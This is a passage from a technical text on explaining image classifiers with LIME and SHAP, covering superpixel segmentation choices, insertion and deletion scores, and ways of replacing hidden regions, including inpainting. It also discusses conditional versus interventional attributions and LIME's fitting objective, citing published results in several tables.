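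Their measure was the Jaccard coefficient, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap.

| Segmentation | Mean Jaccard coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.523 | 0.215 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.856 | 0.183 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 | 0.055 |
| SLIC | 0.964 | 0.012 |
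| Compact watershed | 0.979 | 0.006 |

The default came last by a wide margin, but the other four rows had an advantage because Schallner and colleagues chose their settings to maximize the coefficient that the table reports. Most of the default's poor result was due to its settings. Tuning raised quickshift's coefficient by 0.365, while the best algorithm beat the tuned version by only 0.091.

Such tuning also requires someone who already knows which parts of the image are relevant. Schallner and colleagues expect the algorithms to rank differently on other images, and suggest that Felzenszwalb's algorithm might do best where the relevant features are large and uneven.

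Agreement with a person is also an indirect test of an explanation. If the network had recognized infected cells by a stain at the edge of the slide, a correct explanation would have highlighted the stain and scored badly.

### Insertion and deletion scores

A more direct test changes the image and queries the classifier again, using the explanation's ranking of regions from most to least important. The *deletion score* is computed by hiding the regions in that order and recording the classifier's output at each step. If the ranking is good, the output drops sharply early on, so a low score is better. The *insertion score* is computed by starting with everything hidden and restoring the regions in the same order, and a high score is better. Both scores are usually areas under the curve of recorded outputs, which are close to the average output over the steps.

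The dog photograph has three regions, so they can be ranked in only six ways. The following table uses the simple average over four images, from complete to blank or from blank to complete.

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| face, ears, grass | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| ears, face, grass | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| grass, ears, face | 0.55 | 0.31 | −0.24 |

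For the first ranking, the deletion steps give 0.90, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05, and the insertion steps give 0.05, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.90. The last ranking reverses the first, so its insertion and deletion scores are those of the first, swapped. Reversing any ranking has this effect, because restoring regions in one order produces the same images as hiding them in the opposite order. A random ranking is as likely as its reverse, so random rankings have equal insertion and deletion scores on average. The difference between the two scores therefore indicates how much better a ranking is than chance.

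A low deletion score alone is weak evidence that a ranking of superpixels is good. Suppose a classifier's output falls from 0.9 to almost zero as soon as any tenth of the picture is black. Every ranking, even a random one, then gets an excellent deletion score. The insertion score would be just as low, which is a poor result on that measure, because the output stays near zero until nearly the whole picture is restored.

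### Grids against superpixels

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, used the difference between the two scores to compare more than 300 combinations of methods. They observe that papers usually present an explanation method as a whole, so a reader can't tell whether a good result comes from the formula for the weights or from another part of the method. They therefore split the methods into parts and recombined them. They explained the predictions of three networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. This took close to a billion queries.

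The regions came either from a 7 by 7 grid of squares or from SLIC with 49 centres, so both methods gave about the same number of regions, which differed mainly in shape. Within a hidden region, the replacement colour faded out towards the border. This allowed a second way of assigning weights, in which a pixel near a border receives a mixture of the weights of the regions around it.

The table gives the difference between the insertion and deletion scores in percentage points, averaged over the networks and sampling methods. Of the methods in its columns, RISE averages the classifier's output over all copies in which a region is visible. PDA (prediction difference analysis) takes the output for the original image and subtracts the average output with the region hidden.

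| Regions | Weights | LIME | SHAP | RISE | PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | one per region | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| SLIC | one per region | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 17.1 |
| Grid | blended per pixel | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 16.5 |
| SLIC | blended per pixel | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 17.6 |

With one weight per region, SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points to each method, while the four formulas differ by at most 1.2 points on the same regions. This clearly supports the study's main conclusion that segmentation matters more than the formula. The support is weaker for blended weights, where SLIC adds only 1.0 to 1.6 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst formulas. Blending softens the borders of the squares, so it may already provide some of the benefit of better borders.

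The number of patterns mattered more than either. LIME's result was 6.8 points with 50 random patterns, 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with several thousand. The first figure is so low because 49 regions and a constant make 50 unknowns, so with 50 patterns the regression fits the sample exactly, including its noise. RISE, which only takes averages, reached 16.0 points with the same 50 patterns. A user who can run only a few dozen queries would gain more from using fewer regions, or a different formula, than from drawing better outlines.

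The three networks are old designs. Pihlgren and Främling also point out that their measure concerns the classifier's behaviour and may not reflect how useful an explanation is to a person.

### Regions that follow objects

SLIC and quickshift don't detect objects, so they will separate a dog's white chest from its brown back, and they may join its brown ear to a brown sofa. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces them with a segmentation foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of images to outline whatever objects a picture contains. It mainly uses SAM, the Segment Anything Model.

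The DSEG-LIME method gives SAM a grid of 32 by 32 points, and SAM returns outlines of the things it finds there. The outlines overlap, since a point on a car door may yield both the door and the car. The method discards outlines of fewer than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree by comparing them in pairs. If nearly all the door's pixels lie inside the car, the door becomes a branch of the car. The first explanation uses only the top level of the tree, which contains the largest objects. The method adds pixels outside every outline to the nearest region, then runs LIME as usual.

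A user who wants more detail can request a second round, in which the method splits the regions with the greatest weights into their branches and fits a new explanation. For a photograph of an airliner, the first round highlighted the whole aircraft and the second its fuselage. In another picture, the classifier labelled a cross between a horse and a zebra as "zebra". The first round highlighted the entire animal, but the second highlighted the striped parts, which explains the mistake much better. Some objects have no branches, so both rounds highlight the whole object, as they did for a banana.

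#### Tests on four classifiers

Knab and colleagues compared SAM's regions with those of four older algorithms on 100 images. They adjusted the older algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM, 21 per image on average, and used 256 patterns. LIME then highlighted up to three regions that clearly stood out. In one test, they removed the highlighted regions and counted the images for which this had the desired effect on the prediction. The results for ordinary LIME were as follows:

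| Classifier | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 31 | 39 | 31 |
| ViT-384 | 82 | 74 | 62 | 63 | 67 |
| ConvNeXt | 67 | 64 | 62 | 55 | 53 |

SAM's regions come first in every row, but the lead over SLIC shrinks from 33 images for EfficientNet-B4 to 3 for ConvNeXt. ViT-384 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. ConvNeXt, from 2022, is the most recent design in the comparisons described here. Knab and colleagues also apply the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but illustrate this with only one photograph. The large advantage on EfficientNet-B4 may therefore be weak evidence about newer classifiers.

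Part of the advantage could also come from size. An object is often larger than a superpixel, and removing a larger area does more damage whether or not the explanation is right. The highlighted regions had an average size score of 0.17 with SAM, 0.15 with SLIC and 0.12 with the other algorithms. With DETR, another segmentation network, the score was 0.34, more than twice SLIC's, so its good results are hard to interpret. SAM 2, the successor to SAM, provides better evidence that size alone can't explain the advantage. Its size score of 0.16 was almost equal to SLIC's, but removal succeeded for 34 of 50 images, against 21 with SLIC.

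Keeping only the highlighted regions and hiding everything else gave less clear results. On EfficientNet-B4, the prediction stayed the same for 77 images with SAM and 79 with watershed. A gradual deletion test removed regions in order until the predicted class changed, with lower scores being better. Ordinary LIME scored 1.12 with SAM and 0.81 with SLIC, and SAM's regions did not beat SLIC's on any of the four classifiers. With three modified versions of LIME, however, SAM's regions beat SLIC's by a wide margin. This is puzzling because all the versions gave similar results in the other tests.

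The second round, which uses smaller regions, explained the zebra hybrid in more detail, but on average its explanations accounted for the prediction less completely. On EfficientNet-B4, the number of successful removals fell from 72 to 45, and the number of predictions that stayed the same with only the highlighted regions visible fell from 77 to 63.

Knab and colleagues compared DSEG-LIME with Explain Any Concept, a 2023 method that also uses SAM's regions but gives them Shapley values and draws on the network's internal layers. With a ResNet classifier and 50 images, removal succeeded for 38 images with Explain Any Concept and 27 with DSEG-LIME. Explain Any Concept took an average of 327 seconds per explanation, compared with 8 for DSEG-LIME, and it doesn't work with every classifier.

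#### What people preferred

In a survey by Knab and colleagues, 87 participants rated how well explanations of 20 images explained the predicted concept, on a scale of 1 to 5. SAM's regions averaged 4.16, followed by Felzenszwalb with 3.25, SLIC with 3.01, watershed with 2.59 and quickshift with 1.99. Participants gave SAM the best rating in 1,042 of 1,740 cases, or 60%.

The participants saw the picture, the prediction and the highlighted regions, but they could not know what the classifier had used. A neatly outlined gorilla looks like a good reason for "gorilla" even if the classifier relied on the foliage, so the ratings measure how convincing the explanations look. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how a model works, which is why they also ran the other tests.

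Dividing an image by object outlines can also fail altogether. In a photograph of a hermit crab barely visible against sand, SAM returned the entire image as one region. One region allows only two patterns, the complete picture and the blank one, so the explanation is empty. SLIC still divided the picture because it always produces roughly the number of regions the user requests.

### Scanned documents

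Superpixels are harder to apply to pages of text, which are mostly white and get their meaning from words, tables and layout rather than patches of similar colour. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested LIME on RVL-CDIP, which contains 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 of the scans and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused.

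Besides quickshift and SLIC, they tried regions designed for documents. In one version, text-recognition software drew a box around each piece of text, and each box became a region. Another version divided the page with a plain grid. Others kept the text boxes whole and divided the rest of the page with a grid. In every case, they replaced removed regions with black.

They ran LIME repeatedly on each document and measured how well the runs agreed on the order of the regions, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also report R², the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the linear model reproduces. The last column below is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

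| Regions | Rank agreement | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
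| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

Quickshift's results show why the deletion score should be read alongside the insertion score. Its deletion score of 0.073 is the second best in the table, but its insertion score is the worst. The difference of 0.007 between the two means that its ranking did hardly better than a random order. The classifier's output was low whenever any substantial part of the page was missing.

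Text boxes did best on both scores. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions should match the structure of the document, and the insertion scores support this. The stability figures are harder to interpret because the segmentations also differ in their number of regions. The 4 by 4 grid gave the most stable explanations, although its 16 rectangles ignore the text. Adding finer grids to the text boxes steadily reduced the agreement between runs until it fell below SLIC's, even though the boxes had not changed. When Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of patterns from 100 to 8,000, segmentations with more regions needed more patterns before the order settled.

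The tests on photographs support this. When Knab and colleagues had all the algorithms produce a similar number of regions and repeated each explanation 16 times, the weights varied by almost the same amount, with an average standard deviation of 0.010 for SAM and 0.011 or 0.012 for the others. They also compared SAM with quickshift, which produced many more regions, in a separate test using SLICE, a variant of LIME designed for stability. On average, the weights of 31.3 regions per image changed sign between runs with quickshift, compared with 2.6 with SAM. Much of the instability that papers attribute to the shape of superpixels probably comes from their number. Random sampling also causes instability, but using more patterns reduces this effect.

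R² also has to be interpreted with care, because in an ordinary regression without a penalty, which Telnoff and colleagues used, adding a region can never lower R² on the patterns used for the fit, even if the region is irrelevant. This may be why quickshift has a higher R² than SLIC despite its nearly random ranking, and why R² rises slightly from the 10 by 10 grid to the finest one.

A good fit doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. Dividing the page into text boxes, with the rest as a single region, gave the highest R² of all, but the resulting ranking did worse than chance. The two measures can disagree because R² is computed on random patterns, typically with about half the regions missing, while insertion and deletion follow one path between the complete page and the blank one.

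### Small cues in large regions

Many documents in RVL-CDIP carry an identification code, a short string of characters that differs systematically between classes. A classifier can learn to predict the class from this code alone. Telnoff and colleagues cite Saifullah and colleagues (2024), who found that such codes affected between 25% and 50% of predictions and that standard LIME explanations did not reveal this effect.

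A segmentation can hide a small cue by grouping it with its surroundings. Suppose a code raises the score for "invoice" by 0.60 and a line of text next to it lowers the score by 0.35. If both lie in one region, the region's weight is 0.25, and the code looks unimportant. If the code shares its region only with blank paper, the weight can stay at 0.60, but the highlighted area may be mostly margin, and the reader has to guess which part mattered.

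The segmentation can also split the cue. Suppose three superpixels each contain a piece of the code and the classifier needs all three to recognize it. In a random pattern, the other two pieces are both present only a quarter of the time, so each piece raises the score by 0.15 on average. If all patterns count equally in the fit, the three regions each get a weight of 0.15, whereas a single region containing the whole code would get 0.60. Smaller superpixels would solve the first problem but make this one worse.

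Merged content also affects methods that build on superpixels. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) proposes CAVLI, a method for measuring how much a label such as "cow" depends on a concept such as "grassland". CAVLI finds the superpixels most closely associated with the concept and those most involved in the classification, and measures their overlap. If a superpixel contains both a hoof and the grass around it, the overlap can't show which of them the classifier used.

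To see how often superpixels hide the codes, Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents by hand. The code was the most important region in 15 of them when the regions were text boxes, but with SLIC it was among the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other ten, it ranked about 39th on average and 71st in one case. Someone who looked at the five highlighted regions, as LIME users typically do, would have missed the code in two thirds of those 15 documents.

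Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 documents by the result of one of the two methods they were comparing, so the sample is not neutral. They don't report how often SLIC ranked a code first when the text boxes did not. A direct check would be to cover the code in each of the 15 documents and see whether the prediction changes. Larson and colleagues (2025) hid the codes across the collection, and the accuracy of several modern classifiers, including vision transformers, dropped substantially. The text boxes were therefore probably right about most of the 15 documents. An analyst who already suspects the codes can simply cover them, but discovering them without that suspicion requires regions that are small enough and in the right places, which a general-purpose segmentation may not provide.

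## Replacing the parts that are switched off

The explanation also depends on what the mapping function puts into the regions that are switched off. A network needs a number at every pixel, and no number represents missing content. Zero is black in an ordinary image file, but many programs subtract the average colour of the training photographs before they pass an image to the network, and a zero inserted after that step is mid-grey, as Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) point out in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*.

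Switching off a superpixel can only mean replacing its pixels, which is why Sokol and Flach call the removal of a superpixel ill-defined. Ideally, removing a dog from a photograph would reveal the lawn behind it, but the camera didn't record that part of the lawn. Whatever the software puts there instead, the new score reflects both the loss of the dog and the addition of the replacement, and the attribution combines the two effects.

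### Solid colours

By default, LIME fills each hidden region of an image with that region's mean colour. Sokol and Flach tested this on a photograph that a classifier had labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they hid every region but one, the probability fell to 9% if the hidden regions were black, but only to 77% if they were filled with their mean colours.

Hiding the same regions lowered the predicted probability by 74 percentage points in one case and by 6 when they were filled with their mean colours. An explanation based on mean colours would therefore give these regions very little total weight, although they made up most of the picture. The dog's shape was still visible in the coarse mosaic of mean colours, because superpixel borders tend to follow the outlines of objects and neighbouring patches had slightly different colours. A blurred background is even harder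 to hide this way, because it is already close to its mean colour.

The problem grows as the regions shrink. Suppose a row of eight pixels brightens evenly from 10 to 80 in steps of 10. If the row is a single region, its mean is 45, and painting it in that shade changes the pixels by 20 on average. Two regions of four pixels have means of 25 and 65, and the average change is 10. With four regions the average change is 5, and with eight regions each pixel already equals its region's mean, so nothing changes. Painting the regions black changes the pixels by 45 on average in every case.

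Sokol and Flach showed this effect in a test on 100 photographs, which also included seven alternatives to the mean colour: black, white, red, green, blue, pink and a separate random colour for each region. All seven changed the top class's probability by similar amounts, clearly more than the mean colour did. Sokol and Flach advise against using the mean colour.

That doesn't make the other colours interchangeable for a given photograph, since the test compares averages over many pictures, not explanations. Using a fixed colour assumes that its presence doesn't make any class more or less likely. But a blue patch may suggest water, and a black one hides little of a black cat. A large drop in probability may also come from either the missing content or the strangeness of a picture full of flat patches.

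### Blur and noise

Blurring keeps the rough colours of a region and removes its detail. This switches the region off only if the classifier relies on the detail, and often it doesn't. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs, the average probability of the target class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

They also took 1,000 photographs of birds, outlined each bird with a segmentation network, and replaced it in four ways. One was *inpainting*, in which a second network generates content to fit the surrounding picture. Inception v3 then tried to name the bird:

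| What replaces the bird | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred version of the bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted content | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Agarwal and Nguyen say that blurred or greyed-out objects remain three times as recognizable as inpainted ones. The figures support this for blur, but the ratio for grey is 1.5. Noise produced the least natural pictures but hid the birds best, so the case for inpainting can't rest on how much it hides.

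### Removal in 26 methods

In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) find 14 ways to remove a feature among the 26 methods in their framework. The table groups the main ones and lists the assumptions behind each.

| What stands in for the missing part | Examples | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or another fixed value | RISE, LIME for images | The classifier is neutral towards the value |
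| A blurred version | Meaningful Perturbations | The class depends on fine detail |
| Generated content | FIDO-CA | The generator won't redraw what is missing |
| Values from other data, whatever the remaining parts are | Kernel SHAP | Scores for odd combinations are meaningful |
| Values from other data that fit the remaining parts | SHAP in its exact form | Someone can estimate which values fit |
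| Zeros, in a model trained to expect gaps | INVASE | Training can include missing features |
| A separate model for each set of parts | The 2009 version of IME | The other models reveal something about this one |

A user can combine LIME's regression with any of these replacement rules, because the choice of replacement is independent of how a method computes its weights. Covert and colleagues also give a test for whether a rule removes the missing parts, which is that two inputs that agree on the remaining parts must receive the same score, even if they differ in the missing ones. Blurring fails this test because the blurred patch still depends on what it covers, and large, smooth objects such as mountains stay almost intact. LIME's method for tables also fails, because it draws the replacement from the bins that the original value is not in.

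By the same reasoning, a region's own mean colour fails, because the software computes it from the pixels that are supposed to be missing. Covert and colleagues nevertheless class LIME for images with the methods that use default values. Their example of a default value is a uniform grey, which passes because it does not depend on those pixels.

### Averaging over possible replacements

SHAP avoids the choice of a single replacement by averaging over many. Lundberg and Lee define the score for a pattern as the classifier's expected output given the parts that remain:

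f(h_x(z')) = E[f(z) | z_S]

Here S is the set of parts that are on, z_S holds their values in the explained input, and E is the average over all inputs that share those values. For the dog without its ears, this would be the average score of every possible photograph with this face and lawn. No collection contains enough such photographs, so Lundberg and Lee offer two simplifications. The first assumes that the parts are independent, and the second also assumes that the classifier is linear.

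An invented medical classifier shows what each one costs. It returns 0.9 if a patient's blood pressure is above 150 and 0.1 otherwise. The data cover 20 patients. Of the ten heavy ones, eight have a blood pressure of 160 and two have 120. Of the ten light ones, two have 160 and eight have 120. The explained patient is heavy and has a blood pressure of 160. If the blood pressure is missing, the score is as follows:

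1. **Exact definition.** Average over the heavy patients only: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
2. **Assume independence.** Average over all the patients, half of whom have high blood pressure: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.
3. **Assume linearity as well.** Average the blood pressures first, which gives 140, and run the classifier once: 0.10.

Replacing a switched-off input with its average across the data can describe an unrealistic patient, here one with a blood pressure of 140, which nobody in the data has. Lundberg and Lee treat LIME's replacement as equivalent to this averaging. The two match only loosely for photographs, because LIME averages the pixels within one region of a photograph rather than the same pixels across many photographs.

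Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose method, stops at the second step. For a photograph, this would mean filling the gap with the corresponding pixels from other photographs, one at a time, and averaging the classifier's scores. If the gap covered a dog's ears, for example, one copy might show part of a kitchen in their place.

### Whether to respect correlations

Under the exact definition, weight receives credit even though the medical classifier never reads it, which many people find hard to accept. With nothing known, the expected score is 0.50. Learning that the patient is heavy raises it by 0.24, to 0.74. If the blood pressure is already known, learning the weight adds nothing. The Shapley value averages over these two orders, giving weight 0.12 and blood pressure 0.28. If the features are assumed to be independent, weight gets 0 and blood pressure gets the full 0.40.

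Attributions that respect correlations between features are called *conditional* or *observational*, and those that break them are called *interventional*. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) looks for the best use of each version. For the interventional version, it considers people who have been refused a loan and want to know what to change. Changing an input the bank's model ignores won't help them, however strongly that input correlates with one the model uses. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending platform, to predict defaults. They then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with the average values of those features, in the order of their attributions. The interventional order lowered the predicted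 log odds of default much faster than the other version's.

This outcome was almost inevitable because logistic regression is linear in the log odds. For a linear model, a feature's interventional attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so setting the feature to its average removes exactly that amount. The example still shows that the attributions measure the model's behavior, not whether an applicant can change one feature without affecting others.

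The case for the conditional version is strongest when a scientist cares more about the world than about one model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40, because these attributions also gave credit to genes that the model had left out. They add that an Elastic Net, which researchers use more often for this purpose, spreads its coefficients over correlated genes by itself. Part of the benefit therefore came from compensating for a weakness of the Lasso.

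Credit for an unused input can also be informative. Chen and colleagues used health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index received conditional credit although the model didn't include it. The same effect could reveal that a model relies on substitutes for a characteristic its developers removed, such as ethnicity, although simple correlations can reveal this too.

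There are also arguments against interventional attributions, even for someone who only wants to understand the model. These attributions require scores for combinations that can't occur, such as a very small waist with a very high body mass index. In the longer version of their paper, *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional distribution gives a removal rule consistent with the axioms of probability.

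*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) acknowledges that conditional expectations are hard to estimate and describes the choice between conditional and marginal expectations as an ongoing debate. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and that most explanations aim to describe the model itself. For that aim, marginal expectations have the strong advantage of giving no credit to inputs the model doesn't use, provided that the classifier's scores for impossible inputs are meaningful.

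### Pictures unlike any in training

An image classifier learns from photographs, which don't have grey patches in the shape of superpixels, so there is good reason to doubt its predictions for images that do. Agarwal and Nguyen took 200 photographs and made 500 altered copies of each by greying out random superpixels. A ResNet-50 assigned about a fifth of these 100,000 copies to just three classes, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). When the superpixels were inpainted instead, the copies were spread almost evenly over the classes.

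Other examples show how filling regions with grey distorts the weights. When a grey square covered part of a freight car, the probability of "freight car" fell from 0.83 to 0.39. When background superpixels turned grey and the car stayed visible, it fell to 0.003. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the background mattered far more than the car. In another case, the classifier labelled four of five greyed-out copies of a white dog "paper towel". If nearly every copy scores close to zero, whichever regions are missing, the regression has little variation to fit, and its weights change with each new random sample.

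These scores do describe how the classifier responds to grey patches, but someone who asks why a photograph received its label wants to know how the classifier used the photograph. Training the classifier on pictures with gaps, as INVASE does, would make such pictures ordinary inputs. This doesn't help explain an existing classifier that was trained without them.

### Filling the gaps with generated content

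Agarwal and Nguyen proposed LIME-G, a version of LIME that fills the missing regions using an inpainting network called DeepFill. On ImageNet, it improved the deletion score from 0.136 to 0.117 and reduced the error rate in locating objects from 28.1% to 26.6%. These gains are small, and a third measure hardly changed. The deletion score is also computed by setting pixels to zero, which produces the kind of altered picture that inpainting was supposed to avoid.

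Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, repeat the idea with LaMa, a more recent inpainting network, and call the result LILI. They begin with a photograph of a sticking plaster and eight simple replacements, including black, the mean colour of the whole image, the mean of the neighbouring regions and the median colour at the image's edge. With none of the eight did LIME rank the plaster first, but LILI did. One photograph can't show how often simple colours fail, so their wider measurements matter more. All use Inception v3 and photographs from ImageNet, and the ranges cover different settings of the inpainting:

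| Measure | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency score (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.64 to −1.74 | −1.69 to −1.82 |
| Agreement between runs (1 is perfect) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7 to 9.2 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

The first row compares 50,000 altered copies with 10,000 real photographs by the activations they produce in an Inception network. LILI's copies are by far the closest to real photographs, while DeepFill's are further away than LIME's flat colours. But this closeness doesn't show that the switched-off parts are gone, because an inpainter that redrew every missing object perfectly would also score very well, yet be useless for explanation.

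For the saliency score, Lindl and colleagues cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the regions with large weights, enlarge it to full size and query the classifier. The score is better when the rectangle is small and still gets a high probability. Because the score is a logarithm, LILI's best advantage over LIME, 0.19, is equivalent to getting the same probability from a rectangle about 17% smaller. This gain is modest given how widely the scores vary between photographs, and it comes from the best of four settings tested on the same 100 images.

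The third row contradicts Agarwal and Nguyen's earlier study, in which LIME-G was steadier than LIME. That study compared inpainting against grey, used 500 patterns and measured the similarity of whole heatmaps. Lindl and colleagues compared inpainting against mean colours and measured the order of the ten most important regions. Any of these differences could explain the contradiction, so it remains unclear whether realistic copies make explanations more stable.

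A plausible reason for inpainting to be less stable is that the content it puts in one region depends on which other regions are missing. In the formula for altered images, r normally holds one fixed replacement for each region, but an inpainter fills each region based on everything still visible. The same 0 in a simplified input therefore stands for different content in different patterns.

#### What the inpainter can bring back

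In one of Lindl and colleagues' photographs, the removed superpixel did not quite cover three rose hips, and LaMa painted them back in from the slivers of red left at its border. The classifier remained confident. When Lindl and colleagues widened the gap by eight pixels on every side, LaMa filled it with background and the classifier's probability dropped sharply. But a wider gap also cuts into the neighbouring regions. Over the 100 photographs, a margin of three pixels gave the best average saliency score, and a margin of eight pixels did worse than no margin.

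The network can also restore a part that has left no slivers behind, because the rest of the picture implies it. In the running example, hiding the dog's ears lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.45. Given a dog's face, an inpainter is likely to draw ears above it, and the score may stay near 0.90. The ears then seem unimportant, though the classifier responds to them as before. The dispute over correlations applies here too, because an inpainter approximates the conditional distribution with a single completion. A part loses credit when the rest of the picture implies it, even if the classifier relies on it.

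Hiding the background causes a different problem. Agarwal and Nguyen found that when only a bird was left visible, DeepFill filled the surroundings with feathers and beaks. Some of LIME's random patterns will leave much of the object visible but little of its surroundings. The altered copy then contains more evidence for the class than the original did.

### Explanations without altered inputs

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, reject altered inputs. They require an explanation to come from an unmodified dataset, arguing that the classifier's behaviour matters in practice only on such data. By this standard, LIME and the usual versions of SHAP are invalid. Li and Ting grant that these methods address a different question, how the model behaves across all possible inputs, but see few uses for the answer.

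The DFAX method uses the classifier's predictions for a dataset to score one feature at a time. It estimates how common the explained input's value is among the inputs that received the same class, and subtracts how common it is among all the others. In the medical example, 8 of the 10 patients at high risk are heavy, compared with 2 of the other 10. With simple shares in place of estimated densities, weight therefore scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and blood pressure scores 1.

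DFAX thus gives substantial credit to a feature the classifier never uses. It is also hardly local, since every heavy patient at high risk gets the same score for weight. And it can miss features that matter only in combination. If a class depends on whether two yes/no features differ, and all four combinations are equally common, both features score zero even though together they determine the class.

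On ten datasets, DFAX nevertheless had an average insertion score of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the best of five other methods and 0.55 for SHAP, which did worse than a random ranking. Its average deletion score was also the best, at 0.32 against 0.46. Both tests replace features with random noise. Li and Ting stress that their rule applies to building an explanation and not to evaluating one. But if scores for unnatural inputs are irrelevant to building an explanation, it is hard to see why they should determine how good it is.

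Two of the datasets contain small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The method requires each feature to mean the same thing in every input, which is roughly true of a pixel in a centred digit but not of a superpixel. Li and Ting leave groups of features to future work, so their method does not yet offer an alternative to replacement values for explanations based on superpixels.

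## Fitting the explanation model

Once the classifier has scored the altered inputs, what remains is a regression problem. Ribeiro and colleagues write LIME's objective as:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The explanation ξ(x) is the model g, from a family G of simple models, that minimizes the sum of a loss L and a penalty Ω. The loss measures how badly g reproduces the classifier's scores near x, and the penalty measures how complicated g is. The formula does not specify the family, the loss, the kernel π_x used in the loss, or the penalty. LIME in its usual form is one choice of these four components.

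### The terms of the objective

The family G can include any model that takes zeros and ones as input and that a person can understand, such as a linear model, a decision tree or a list of rules. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models of the form g(z') = w · z', with one weight per part and no constant term.

**The loss L.** They use the squared error on the sampled patterns:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z'))²

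Here z is the altered input h_x(z'). Because of the square, one error of 0.2 costs as much as four errors of 0.1.

**The locality kernel π_x.** This factor decides how much an error on each pattern counts:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance between the altered input and the original, and σ is the kernel width. An error has a weight of 1 at distance 0, and this falls to 0.37 at distance σ and 0.02 at distance 2σ. The weights can depend heavily on σ.

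The penalty Ω measures the explanation model's complexity, which can be the number of non-zero weights for a linear model or the depth for a tree. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for models with at most K non-zero weights and to infinity for all others, so a model with more than K is never chosen, however well it fits. They keep K constant but suggest that it could vary with the input or with how much the user can handle.

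### The algorithm

Finding the exact minimum would mean trying every set of K parts. With 72 superpixels and K = 10, there are about 536 billion such sets. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a shortcut they call K-Lasso, which makes the whole algorithm run as follows:

1. **Sample.** Draw N patterns by switching off random parts of x'.
2. **Score and weight.** Map each pattern to an input, query the classifier, and compute the kernel's value.
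3. **Choose K parts.** Fit a Lasso, which minimizes the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. If λ is large enough, every weight is zero. As λ falls, parts enter the model, usually one at a time, and the algorithm stops when it has K of them.
4. **Refit.** Discard the Lasso's weights, which the penalty has pulled towards zero, and fit the K chosen parts again by least squares.

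The shortcut doesn't guarantee the best set of K parts. If two parts tend to be on or off together in the sample, the Lasso may pick the less useful one first.

The Python package that accompanies the paper departs from this description in several ways. The table compares the paper with the package's default settings for images:

| Step | Paper | Package |
|---|---|---|
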